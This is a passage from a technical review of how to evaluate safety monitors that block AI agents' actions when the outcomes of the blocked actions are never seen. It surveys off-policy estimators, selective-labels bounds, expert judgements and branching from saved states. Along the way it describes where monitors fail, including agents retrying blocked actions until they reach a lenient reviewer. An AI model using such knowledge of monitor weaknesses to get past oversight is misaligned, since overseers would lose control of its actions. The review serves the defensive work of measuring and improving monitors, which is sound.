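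The researchers tested this system, ADWM, on four benchmarks covering question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. They made weaker versions of each new agent by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its actions with random ones, then compared ADWM's ranking of the versions with their real results. Across six configurations, the rank correlation averaged 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The average was −0.61 for ordinary weighting and −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator, because the likelihood ratios between old and new agents spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

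These results show that ADWM can usually distinguish a competent agent from one that acts largely at random. Five of the six configurations ranked only five versions, and for one of those five the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The researchers tested ADWM's rankings but not the accuracy of its predicted values, so it might correctly rank a new agent as worse without showing whether that agent would cause 15 harms or 50.

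They also did not test a log from which a control had removed all examples of some action, and they say their experiments don't cover evaluation fully outside the log's support. Their design deliberately keeps simulated observations close to the logged ones, which is a reason for caution. If the monitor had blocked every command to delete live data, the world model would probably give a familiar, harmless response to such a command. *GlobeBench* (2026) cites findings that the usefulness of text-based world models depends on how much behaviour their data cover, and that some simulators block actions that the real environment would accept.

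**A correction based on similar answers.** Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, address a simpler task, in which a model gives one answer to each prompt. People have rated the old model's answers but not the new one's, and AI judges have scored both. The estimate is

average AI score of the new answers + Σ w_i (human rating_i − AI score_i),

where the sum covers the old answers. This resembles the doubly robust formula, but the weights w_i do not come from likelihoods. The method converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then chooses the weights that make the old answers as similar as possible to the new ones, so the judges' errors on similar old answers count most.

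Xiang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They estimated how often people would prefer the target's answer to a rival's. The table gives the average error in percentage points when the method combines several small AI judges. "Unweighted correction" uses the same formula with equal weights, and the last column uses one much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, as the only judge.

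| Target | OTROPE | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | One large judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human answers | 7.1 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 22.8 |

The gains on Chatbot Arena, in the last two rows, are clear, but the lead for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not, because OTROPE's error there had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over ten repetitions. An estimate that is off by 5 or 10 points may be acceptable for a win rate near one half, but it would be useless for a harm rate of 0.1%.

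OTROPE has not been tested on a log with all examples of one kind removed either. Its theory assumes that every kind of answer the new model gives also appears among the old model's rated answers, at least in their numerical representation. A filter that removed every answer about making weapons would break this assumption. The method would still return an estimate, because its weights always add up to 1. It would match the new model's weapons answers to the nearest remaining rated answers, perhaps about school chemistry, and assume that the AI judges make the same errors on both.

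A company that has run its monitor silently for a month could carry out the missing test. It knows the outcomes of all 500 flagged actions, including the 100 that did harm. It could delete those 500 records, train either method on the rest, and check how close the estimate comes to 100.

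## When nothing may be let through: selective-labels methods and bounds

Some blocked actions are too dangerous to run silently or release at random. If a monitor stops a command that would publish a hospital's patient records, the company cannot let one in 20 such commands through to see what happens. An evaluator may still be able to learn from similar cases that somebody else allowed, because decision-makers rarely all block the same cases.

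### Contraction: making a lenient judge stricter

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a way to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers without estimating any missing outcomes. It starts from the most lenient decision-maker, whose records contain the most outcomes. For bail, the steps are:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate. Suppose this judge heard 1,000 cases and released 900 people, 90 of whom later missed a court date.
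2. Choose a lower release rate for the comparison, such as a stricter judge's 70%.
3. Let the algorithm rank the 900 released people by risk and withdraw the riskiest until 700 remain. It withdraws 900 − 0.7 × 1,000 = 200 people.
4. Count the failures among the remaining 700 and divide by all 1,000 cases. If 60 of the 90 failures were among the 200 people withdrawn, 30 remain, and the failure rate is 3%.

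| | Cases | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 1,000 | 900 | 90 |
| Strict judge | 1,000 | 700 | 50 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 1,000 | 700 | 30 |

The algorithm leaves 20 fewer failures at the strict judge's release rate. With 1,000 cases each, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 3 to 37.

The table also shows how well the strict judge chose whom to detain. The strict judge detained 200 more people than the lenient judge and had 40 fewer failures, so about 20% of the extra detentions prevented a failure. The algorithm's 200 extra detentions would have prevented 60 failures, a rate of 30%. These percentages are the precision of the extra detentions, and calculating them did not require releasing anyone just for the evaluation.

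Contraction requires cases to be assigned to judges as if at random. If the lenient judge mostly hears minor charges, the algorithm's 30 failures partly reflect an easier caseload. The judges must also differ in leniency. If every judge releases 70% of defendants, the algorithm can't detain anyone the judges released without falling below the release rate at which it is being compared.

The result applies to a lenient judge followed by an algorithm, and the algorithm alone can give a different result. Suppose the algorithm ranked all 1,000 people and would release 40 of the 100 whom the lenient judge detained. To keep the release rate at 70%, it would withdraw 40 more of the judge's releases, 5 of whom missed court. That leaves 25 known failures plus 0 to 40 unknown ones. The algorithm alone would have fewer failures than the strict judge's 50 if fewer than 25 of the 40 detainees it released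 would have missed court.

For the same reason, contraction cannot evaluate a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge. A rule that released 950 people would release at least 50 whom this judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The previous section's test of a stricter threshold, 0.70, was a simple contraction, with the present monitor as the lenient judge. Testing a threshold of 0.90 this way would require a more lenient monitor.

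### Bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 bail cases from New York City. They trained an algorithm on released defendants and simulated the results if it had made the bail decisions. In the main analysis, "crime" means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Crime would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

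The main objection is that judges see things missing from the data, so ignorability may fail. If judges jail defendants who arrive drunk, for example, jailed defendants are riskier than released ones with the same record. The simulation uses the behavior of released defendants to predict how jailed ones would behave, so it would underestimate the crime committed by the additional defendants the algorithm would release.

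Contraction avoids this problem because it counts only people whom judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the most lenient fifth of judges and let the algorithm choose additional people to detain. It achieved the same fall in crime as the next fifth of judges while detaining about half as many additional people. Judges also seem to have made mistakes in whom they released. They released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. If the judges had seen something reassuring in these defendants, it was often misleading.

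This evidence supports using the algorithm to choose extra people to detain. The 41.9% figure is less certain because it depends on releasing people whom judges jailed. Judges may also have had aims that a count of missed court dates doesn't measure, such as preventing violence.

### Who could play the lenient judge for AI

The nearest equivalent to a court is a team of human reviewers. Suppose the monitor sends each flagged action to whichever reviewer is free, and some reviewers approve 5% of these actions while others approve 30%. The evaluator can start with the most lenient reviewer's approvals and test any stricter rule on them. A careless reviewer is as useful as a thoughtful one, because the method uses only the outcomes. The evaluator can check that the assignment was close to random by comparing the scores and types of actions each reviewer received.

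Retries can spoil the comparison, a problem with no parallel in court. If a strict reviewer blocks an action and the agent tries again, the second attempt may go to a lenient reviewer. Lenient reviewers would then receive more of the actions that others had already refused. The company can prevent this by sending every attempt from one task to the same reviewer.

Customer settings also vary, but customers don't choose them at random. A bank may pick the strictest setting and a game studio the loosest, so the actions that run under the loose setting would show what happens in game development rather than banking. A fair comparison would require the company to assign default settings at random. Even then, customers may change how they use the agent in response to the setting they get. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds this kind of feedback to the missing-outcome problem.

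Successive versions of a monitor can serve as lenient and strict judges if one blocks more than the other. However, the agents and their work may change between versions. A gradual upgrade is better if the company randomly chooses which customers move first, because both versions then run at the same time on similar work.

Judges in the same court may have different release rates, but identical copies of one monitor all apply the same rule. Small random differences in the copies' scores change decisions only about actions close to the threshold. A company that wants more variation could assign tasks at random to monitors from different developers, though some of these would probably miss more harm than its current monitor.

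None of these sources helps with actions that everyone blocks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives a bail example from New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. The records would contain no outcomes for such defendants, however many judges the state has.

### Bounds that assume nothing

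For actions that everyone blocks, the evaluator can still calculate which answers remain possible. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reviews partial identification, a branch of econometrics that reports the full range of values compatible with the data. The calculation divides the cases into those with and without known outcomes:

harm rate if every action ran = (harm rate of executed actions × share executed) + (harm rate of blocked actions × share blocked).

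For the running example, the first term is 0.01%. The second is the share blocked, 0.5%, times a harm rate that could be anything from 0% to 100%. The total is therefore between 0.01% and 0.51%, and the true value is 0.11%. The range is only half a percentage point wide, but its upper end is 51 times its lower end. Its width equals the share of missing outcomes, so a year of similar logs gives the same range as a month.

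Three statisticians proposed a related calculation for surveys in 1954, but one of them, William Cochran, later judged the resulting ranges too wide to be useful. Manski argues that researchers should accept a wide range when the evidence supports nothing narrower. He calls it "incredible certitude" to get an exact answer from an assumption that nobody can defend.

A common assumption of this kind is that outcomes are missing at random, which here would mean that blocked actions are harmful at the same rate as executed ones. The monitor would then have blocked 500 × 10/99,500 ≈ 0.05 harmful actions. But this assumes that the monitor is no better than chance at picking out harmful actions, which is what the evaluation is meant to test. Medical researchers have long known a similar error as verification bias. A test's measured accuracy can be wrong if only the patients doctors chose for a definitive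 test have confirmed diagnoses. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this bias in a study of heart tests.

A range can be enough to make a decision. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst shortfall from the best possible choice is smallest. Suppose the company counts each harm as two hours of lost work and each needless block as five minutes, and has no other control. If it keeps the monitor and none of the 500 blocked actions was harmful, it wastes about 42 hours a month. If it drops the monitor and all 500 were harmful, it loses the equivalent of 1,000 hours. Under this rule, it should keep the monitor unless it can establish that no more than 40 of the blocked actions were harmful. A manager might object that the rule gives great weight to a case nobody expects, in which every block was right.

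### Combining several decision-makers

Ranges become much narrower when several decision-makers receive similar cases. In Manski's example, the records of three clinicians put a survival probability between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients have the same true probability, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The second and third clinicians' ranges set these limits, although the first clinician's range is the narrowest.

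The next table applies this to three monitors that each receive 100,000 similar actions. For each monitor, the total number of harmful actions is at least the number of harmful actions that ran, and at most that number plus all blocked actions.

| Monitor | Blocked | Harmful actions that ran | Possible number of harmful actions proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present monitor | 500 | 10 | 10 to 510 |
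| Older version | 150 | 60 | 60 to 210 |
| Another developer's monitor | 400 | 80 | 80 to 480 |
| All three combined | | | 80 to 210 |

The true number is 110. The present monitor let 10 harmful actions run, so it must have blocked between 70 and 200. Its precision is therefore between 14% and 40%, and its recall between 88% and 95%. The other developer's monitor is the worst of the three, but it raises the lower limit because it let through harmful actions that the others blocked. Chance differences between the three sets of actions would widen these ranges somewhat.

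The two weaker monitors let through 120 more harmful actions than the present one would have, so a company shouldn't install a poor monitor just to get this information. But if the older version is still running on some tasks during a gradual upgrade, the harm will occur anyway, and the evaluator may as well learn from it.

### How much an assumption narrows the range

With only one monitor, the evaluator has to make assumptions to narrow the range. Stronger assumptions give more informative but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

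It seems safe to assume that blocked actions are at least as likely to be harmful as executed ones. But only 10 in 99,500 executed actions did harm, so this assumption raises the minimum number of harmful blocked actions from 0 to 0.05. It would be far more useful if harm were common. For example, if 30% of executed actions did harm, the monitor's precision would have to be at least 30%.

The evaluator could add an upper limit by assuming that blocked actions are at most k times as likely to be harmful as executed ones. The number of harmful blocked actions, h, is then on average between 0.05 and 0.05k. The next table shows the results for several values of k. Its last two rows use a better comparison group, the 600 executed actions that scored between 0.70 and 0.80, 4 of which did harm.

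| Assumption about the 500 blocked actions | Harmful blocks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 500 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 98% |
| At least as harmful as executed actions | 0.05 to 500 | 0.01% to 100% | 0.5% to 98% |
| The same, and at most 100 times as harmful | 0.05 to 5 | 0.01% to 1% | 0.5% to 33% |
| The same, and at most 1,000 times as harmful | 0.05 to 50 | 0.01% to 10% | 0.5% to 83% |
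| At least as harmful as actions scoring 0.70 to 0.80 | 3.3 to 500 | 0.7% to 100% | 25% to 98% |
| The same, and at most 40 times as harmful | 3.3 to 133 | 0.7% to 27% | 25% to 93% |
| True value | 100 | 20% | 91% |

The blocked actions are about 2,000 times as harmful as the executed ones, so a limit of 100 times, or even 1,000, produces a range that excludes the true value. Because people have little feel for such ratios when harm is rare, an evaluator can easily choose a limit that makes a good monitor look useless.

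Comparing blocked actions with those just below the threshold raises the minimum recall from 0.5% to 25%, assuming that harm doesn't become less common as scores rise. The 25% figure still depends on only four harms, and would fall to about 8% if the true rate were closer to 1 in 600. The upper limit of 40 times remains a judgement that cannot be checked against the log.

An evaluator can also calculate how many of the blocked actions must have been harmful to justify the monitor. If preventing a harm saves two hours and a needless block wastes five minutes, the monitor saves at least as much time as it wastes if at least 20 of the 500 blocked actions were harmful. That harm rate would be about 400 times the average for executed actions, or 6 times the rate for executed actions scoring between 0.70 and 0.80. People who know the system may be able to agree that the second ratio is at least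 6, even if they can't agree on its exact value.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) generalise this approach. The evaluator states how much the average outcome may differ between selected and unselected cases with the same recorded features. Their method bounds measures of a predictor's performance, such as its mean squared error.

### Comparing two rules when neither has a known error rate

One rule can be certainly better than another even when the ranges of their possible error counts overlap. Suppose agents propose 100 commands of one type. The present rule blocks 40 and lets 60 run, of which 35 do harm. It has made 35 errors, plus one for each harmless command among the 40 it blocked, so between 35 and 75 in all. A rule that blocked all 100 would make 25 errors by blocking the harmless commands that ran, plus the same unknown number among the 40, so between 25 and 65 in all. The new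 rule therefore makes exactly 10 fewer errors, whatever the 40 would have done.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study a more complicated comparison between rules that affect two groups of people. They compare the rules on each group's error rate and on a measure of unfairness, such as the difference between the groups' block rates. A rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if every other rule that does better on one of these three measures does worse on another. For example, a company could ask whether its monitor makes needless mistakes for customers who write in English, for those who write in other languages, or for both.

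Liu and colleagues show how to check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the present rule on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. These results hold without any assumption about which outcomes are missing, but only for particular measures of accuracy and fairness.

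The researchers also provide statistical tests that allow for sampling error, but these require both ignorability and positivity, and a monitor with a fixed threshold lacks positivity. The researchers have not yet applied their methods to real data.

### Certificates for the worst errors

A monitor with a low average error may still make a few very large errors. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) calculates bounds on conditional value-at-risk, which here is the average prediction error in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For example, if a monitor gives an action a 1% chance of doing harm and the action does harm, the squared error is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

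The method limits how far hidden cases may differ from observed ones with the same record. It does this with odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the limit is Γ and the observed harm rate is p, the hidden harm rate must lie between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

For p = 50% and Γ = 2, the range is one third to two thirds. For the monitor, the harm rate is 0.67% among actions just below the threshold, and the true rate among blocked actions is 20%. A range built from the first rate would include the second only if Γ were at least about 37.

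This formula can understate risk when harm is rare. If none of the observed actions of some kind did harm, p is 0 and both limits are 0 for any finite Γ, however large, so the method treats every hidden action of that kind as harmless. An evaluator with few recorded harms should therefore group similar actions together or set a minimum harm rate by judgement.

Mansouri's certificate is a range that covers every tail risk compatible with the data and the chosen Γ, with an extra margin for sampling error. If the top of the range is below a company's limit, the predictor meets the limit under those assumptions. In simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases narrowed the range's average width from 0.614 to 0.147. The part of the width due to hidden outcomes stayed at about 0.095, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

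Hidden outcomes can also change which model looks best. Mansouri used 390,644 loan applications to LendingClub, of which 53,367 led to loans with known repayment. Among accepted applicants, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail risk of the three models compared. When Mansouri estimated risk for all applicants, the same model had the highest, at 0.813 compared with 0.733 for the best model. This reversal depends on extrapolation, because none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 received a loan.

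For a firmer test, Mansouri took loans with known outcomes and hid about 55% of them in 20 different ways, with a true Γ of 3. With Γ set to 3, the ranges correctly ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models on the worst 5% of cases and left the other 23 undecided. Treating hidden loans as no different from observed ones produced a ranking for all 120 pairs across two tail levels, but 16 were wrong. When Mansouri assumed a Γ below 2, none of the ranges contained the true risk before the margin for sampling error was added, so the certificate's reliability depends on the chosen limit.

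### Choosing which outcomes to find out

Mansouri's method also ranks hidden outcomes by how much revealing each one would reduce the uncertainty. An outcome is worth learning if its probability is very uncertain, it would make a large difference to the tail loss, and it is easy to obtain. In the loan tests, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16% for random choices. Choosing the cases with predictions closest to 50% can be inefficient, because the error of such a prediction is about the same whichever outcome occurs.

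A company could use the same idea to decide which blocked actions to investigate first. Suppose one action has a 5% to 60% chance of doing $10,000 of damage, and another has a 0% to 100% chance of doing $500. The range of expected damage is $5,500 wide for the first and $500 wide for the second. If both investigations cost the same, the company should start with the first, even though it knows less about whether the second would do harm.

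Investigating a block is harder than investigating a loan. Mansouri assumes that the outcome already exists and that somebody can look it up, as when a hospital obtains records from another hospital. A blocked action has no such record. The company can examine a saved copy of the system or ask an expert, but this gives only an estimate of what would have happened, which may be wrong. The company can still use the ranking to decide which blocks to investigate.

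### When experts supply the missing answer

If no outcome exists, an evaluator may use an expert's judgement instead. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) propose doing this only where experts almost always make the same decision. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions. Where the model gives less than a 5% chance that experts would make the decision that reveals an outcome, they treat the experts' presumed prediction as the outcome.

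They tested this on reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the data show whether a child in an investigated case entered care within two years. If workers would almost certainly dismiss a report, the method assumes that the child would not have entered care. The assumption made no difference to overall accuracy on the real data, probably because few reports were that clear.

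The method did much better on partly simulated data, but the researchers had set the outcome in that data to "no placement" for every report that their simulated workers dismissed. The test therefore shows that the method can learn from correct experts, but it does not show that real experts are correct.

The method can go badly wrong when applied to the monitor, because agreement is evidence only if it comes from people who could have disagreed, and a fixed threshold is perfectly consistent. The method would therefore count all 500 blocks as harmful. It would give a precision of 100% and a recall of 98%, the highest figures possible given the log, when true precision is 20%.

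Human reviewers can fail in the same way. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 10% of commands. If their errors are independent, they agree on 73% of commands and are all wrong about 1 in 1,000. If their errors all come from a shared mistaken belief, such as that a certain cleanup tool is malware, their agreement rises to 100%, but they are all wrong about 1 in 10.

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) extend the method to records in which only one expert judged each case. They examine whether a predicted decision rests on the past choices of many experts or of only one or two. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share errors or biases, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. Comparing how experts treat different demographic groups can reveal warning signs, but it cannot show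 conclusively whether the experts share errors or biases.

Experts can also estimate the missing outcome directly. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors may withdraw life support if recovery seems unlikely. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 comatose patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because treatment was ended or another complication killed them. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued.

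Shen and colleagues measure a model's accuracy on patients with known outcomes and, separately, its agreement with the experts on the others, rather than treating these estimates as the truth. Models with similar accuracy on the known cases sometimes gave quite different predictions for the unknown ones. Training their own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known cases, a conflict that a single overall score would have hidden.

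The experts could all be too pessimistic without anyone noticing. Doctors who believe that a certain kind of patient never recovers will withdraw treatment, and every such patient will die, which seems to confirm the belief. Reviewers with the same training would then give the same low estimates. Even careful experts may disagree, because the case summary may not contain enough information to settle the question.

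In AI, a security team could make the equivalent error by believing that a certain command is always dangerous. The monitor blocks every use of the command, so the team never sees a harmless one, and its reviewers later judge that each block was right. An AI model that judges the blocked actions could repeat the error if its developers trained it on the team's decisions.

The company can partly test its reviewers by also giving them executed actions whose known outcomes are hidden from them. The 600 actions that scored between 0.70 and 0.80 are a good choice because they most resemble the blocked ones. If reviewers call 60 of them harmful when only 4 were, their estimates for the blocked actions are probably too high. Accurate judgments would be less conclusive, since reviewers who can recognise a harmless cleanup command may still misjudge the more unusual commands that the monitor always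 blocks.

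## Playing out the trajectories that were cut off

A reviewer who judges a blocked command has to imagine what the agent would have done next. If the company saved the system's state just before the block, an evaluator can restore it in a safe copy and let the agent continue. Repeating this with different decisions is called branching. It can show how a trajectory might have ended without causing real harm, even for actions that everyone blocks, but the results are reliable only if the copy behaves like the real system.

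### Safety drivers who took over

Waymo used a form of this method to evaluate its self-driving cars. In 2019 its test cars in Phoenix, Arizona, carried trained operators who could take over the driving at any moment. A takeover hides an outcome just as a block does, because nobody learns whether the car would have hit something. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company estimated what the software would have done:

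1. Restore the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, along with its sensor recordings.
2. Run the software forward from there, using the version that was in the car that day. Waymo had improved later versions by studying these same takeovers, so they would have made the 2019 cars look safer than they were.
3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users. If it doesn't, count no contact.
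4. If it does, simulate how the other road users would have reacted, and check again.

The last step matters because the recordings show people reacting to how the operator drove. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps up speed. The car behind has no reason to brake. If the evaluator replays that car's recorded path behind a simulated car that slows down, the two collide, although a real driver would probably have braked. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve.

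The study covers 6.1 million miles, 65,000 of them with nobody behind the wheel, and counts every contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. It reports 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Twenty contacts actually happened, but two of them would have been worse without the takeover, so the researchers count those two as simulated. By this estimate, the operators prevented 27 contacts and made two milder.

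More than 99.9% of takeovers would have ended without contact, so counting every takeover as an averted collision would overstate the benefit more than a thousandfold. The low contact rate doesn't show that operators were too cautious, because only a tiny fraction of takeovers were related to safety. Ignoring the takeovers would also be a mistake, because five of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag happened only in simulation.

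Schwall and colleagues warn that their simulations show what could have happened, which may differ from what would have happened. Their model gives each driver one fixed reaction, whereas a real driver might have been distracted. For the simulated head-on collision with a car travelling the wrong way at night, they assume that the car's driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. They do not simulate collisions that might follow the first, and they say the mileage is too small to estimate how often severe crashes occur.

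Contacts are so rare that even small errors in the simulation matter a great deal. The published percentage implies at least 27,000 takeovers, so if the simulation wrongly showed no contact in one of every 1,000, it missed about as many contacts as it found. Outsiders can't easily check for such errors because Waymo keeps its models of human reactions private.

### Many endings from one state

Waymo reports one simulated ending for each takeover. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) generate many endings from each saved state. They study simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A monitor raises an alarm if the robot seems to be failing.

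The researchers let each task run to its end and saved the complete state of the simulator and the controller every 8 or 10 steps. They then restored these checkpoints and ran several branches forward from each one. In some branches the robot continued, while in others it first followed a recovery script in which it paused, opened its gripper if it was holding something, drew back its arm and then resumed. Small random disturbances made the branches differ. Each checkpoint got four branches per option, and borderline ones got 16. The 1,562 original runs, of which 262 failed, produced 128,340 branches.

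A branch is informative only if the restored state behaves like the original. The researchers therefore replayed 3,000 checkpoints without new disturbances, and all of them reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly. In a stricter test, however, the restored robot's observations did not match those in the original run on tasks with artificial sensor noise. The researchers corrected the software and reran the affected branches. Evaluators should therefore compare both the system's observations and its movements after a restart with the original run.

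The branches show how long a failing run could still have been saved. The recoverability horizon is the latest checkpoint from which the best available option succeeds with at least a chosen probability, here 50%:

H = max{t : V(s_t) ≥ 0.5},

where s_t is the saved state at step t and V is the highest chance of success among the options. Because four branches are few, the researchers use a cautious estimate of V, and two successes out of four are not enough to pass.

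The horizon depends on what the robot can do after an alarm. One controller, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 tasks in the main test. Only 14 of these runs had any recoverable checkpoint if the robot simply continued, compared with 34 if it could also use the recovery script. Among the 14, the median horizon was step 44 of 220. But on a deliberately weakened version of the controller, fewer failures were recoverable when the robot used the script instead of continuing (43 of 51, compared with 50 of 51).

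Most alarms came after the horizon, but this alone does not show that the monitors were slow. Alarms raised at random times also came too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because the chance to recover often ended early.

### When false alarms cancel the benefit

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also ask whether acting on an alarm is worth the cost. Suppose every alarm stops the robot, resets the scene and starts the task again. Stopping a run that would have failed saves time, while stopping one that would have succeeded wastes a reset. The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor still breaks even is

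f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d c (T_f − t_d) / [1 + c (t_fa − T_s) + C_never].

The table defines each symbol and gives its value for a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has stopped making progress. Costs are measured in resets.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 13.7% |
| d | Share of failures that trigger an alarm | 87.9% |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 |
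| T_f | Average length of a detected failure if nobody stops it | 220 steps |
| t_d | Average time of the alarm in those failures | Step 133 |
| t_fa | Average time of a false alarm | Step 62 |
| T_s | Average length of the falsely stopped runs, had they continued | 116 steps |
| C_never | Average cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes | 0.297 |

In the fraction that follows p/(1 − p), the numerator is the average number of resets saved per failure, about 0.079. The denominator is the number of resets a false alarm adds, about 1.24, since the robot loses a reset and has to do the task again. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 16 failures. Failures are also less common than successes, so the monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%, well below its actual rate of 7.25%.

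Even a detector that recognised every failure at step 0 would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on less than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, across the two main controllers. These limits depend on how bad a failure is. In this model, a failed run wastes time but breaks nothing, and a reset takes as long as ten typical successful runs. A monitor that prevents damage can raise more false alarms and still be worth using. In the running example, a harm wastes two hours and a needless block five minutes, so averting 100 harms saves as much time as 2,400 needless blocks waste. The break-even false-positive rate is therefore 2,400/99,890, or 2.4%, six times the monitor's actual rate of 0.4%.

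Common measures of detection would not have revealed the robot monitors' poor value. The researchers tested 15 combinations of monitor and test set on five measures of accuracy and timing, and the monitors passed 61 of the 75 tests. But none of the 15 combinations showed a lower cost than never intervening. The gap is large, though the counts are only descriptive because the 90 tests overlap and are not independent.

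Part of the explanation is that every failure in the data lasted until the 220-step limit, so a score that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers looked only at an early part of each run, the no-progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Comparing monitors with random alarms was also a poor test of their value, because a monitor the researchers had deliberately reversed passed it too.

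One type of monitor did reduce costs in three of six evaluations on weakened controllers, which failed more often. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but they still showed no benefit on the main controllers.

### Interventions on language-model agents

*RESCUE* builds on two studies that found the same gap between predicting failure and preventing it in language-model agents. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicts very accurately whether an agent will fail (AUROC 0.94). When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On questions that require facts from several articles, undoing actions cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, while another model, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70%.

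The difference lies in how the agents respond. Vasudev and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of failing tasks that succeed with the intervention, and the disruption rate as the share of successful tasks that fail with it. Then

change in success = failure rate × recovery rate − success rate × disruption rate.

If an agent already succeeds often, intervening can help only a little but can do a lot of harm. In the question-answering test, all the observed losses came from interventions at the very start, when the agent would have succeeded immediately if left alone.

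The researchers recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the intervention. In one such pilot on simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, and the intervention had a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. From these rates, the formula predicts a gain of 4 to 5 percentage points, but the largest significant gain in the full test of 202 tasks was 2.8 points. A pilot this small gives only a rough disruption rate, because only about five of the 50 tasks succeed in each run without the intervention.

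Chance can also produce apparent recoveries and disruptions. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving any task, and an evaluator runs each task twice with no intervention. About 80% of the tasks that failed the first time will succeed the second time, and about 20% of those that succeeded will fail. The net change is zero on average, but the separate rates look substantial. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run* (2026), on coding agents, therefore recommends comparing actions such as retries at equal numbers of attempts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the related problem that a monitor may seem accurate because it detects difficult tasks, and examines how much of that accuracy remains when comparing good and bad runs of the same task.

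Branching makes the comparison fairer because all versions share the same steps up to the decision. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents to a chosen point and kept a replay only if every step matched the original. From there they tried continuing, handing the task to an expert and quitting. When a failure predictor's score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The score could not distinguish these cases because it estimated only how likely the agent was to fail, not whether an expert could still help.

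Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor to predict the value of intervening instead of failure. Average regret, the value lost by not choosing the best branch, fell from 0.51 to 0.09. On 300 new tasks with a stronger model as the expert, a controller trained on the branches handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%. A controller that relied on predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where intervening meant only asking the same model to check its answer.

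Running both continuations took about twice as much compute as running one. Running only a quarter of the additional branches, chosen where the predictions were most uncertain, kept 92% of the benefit. These experiments measured completed tasks rather than harm, and mostly used small or older models, so the percentages may not apply to a safety monitor on a current agent. The method still applies, because a block can also rescue a run, ruin it or make no difference.

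### Branching a software agent

The sample log record for task 3,107 includes a saved state from just before step 12, when the monitor blocked a command to delete the folder "q1-exports". An evaluator could use it as follows:

1. Take the snapshot before the action, including the files, permissions and agent's memory.
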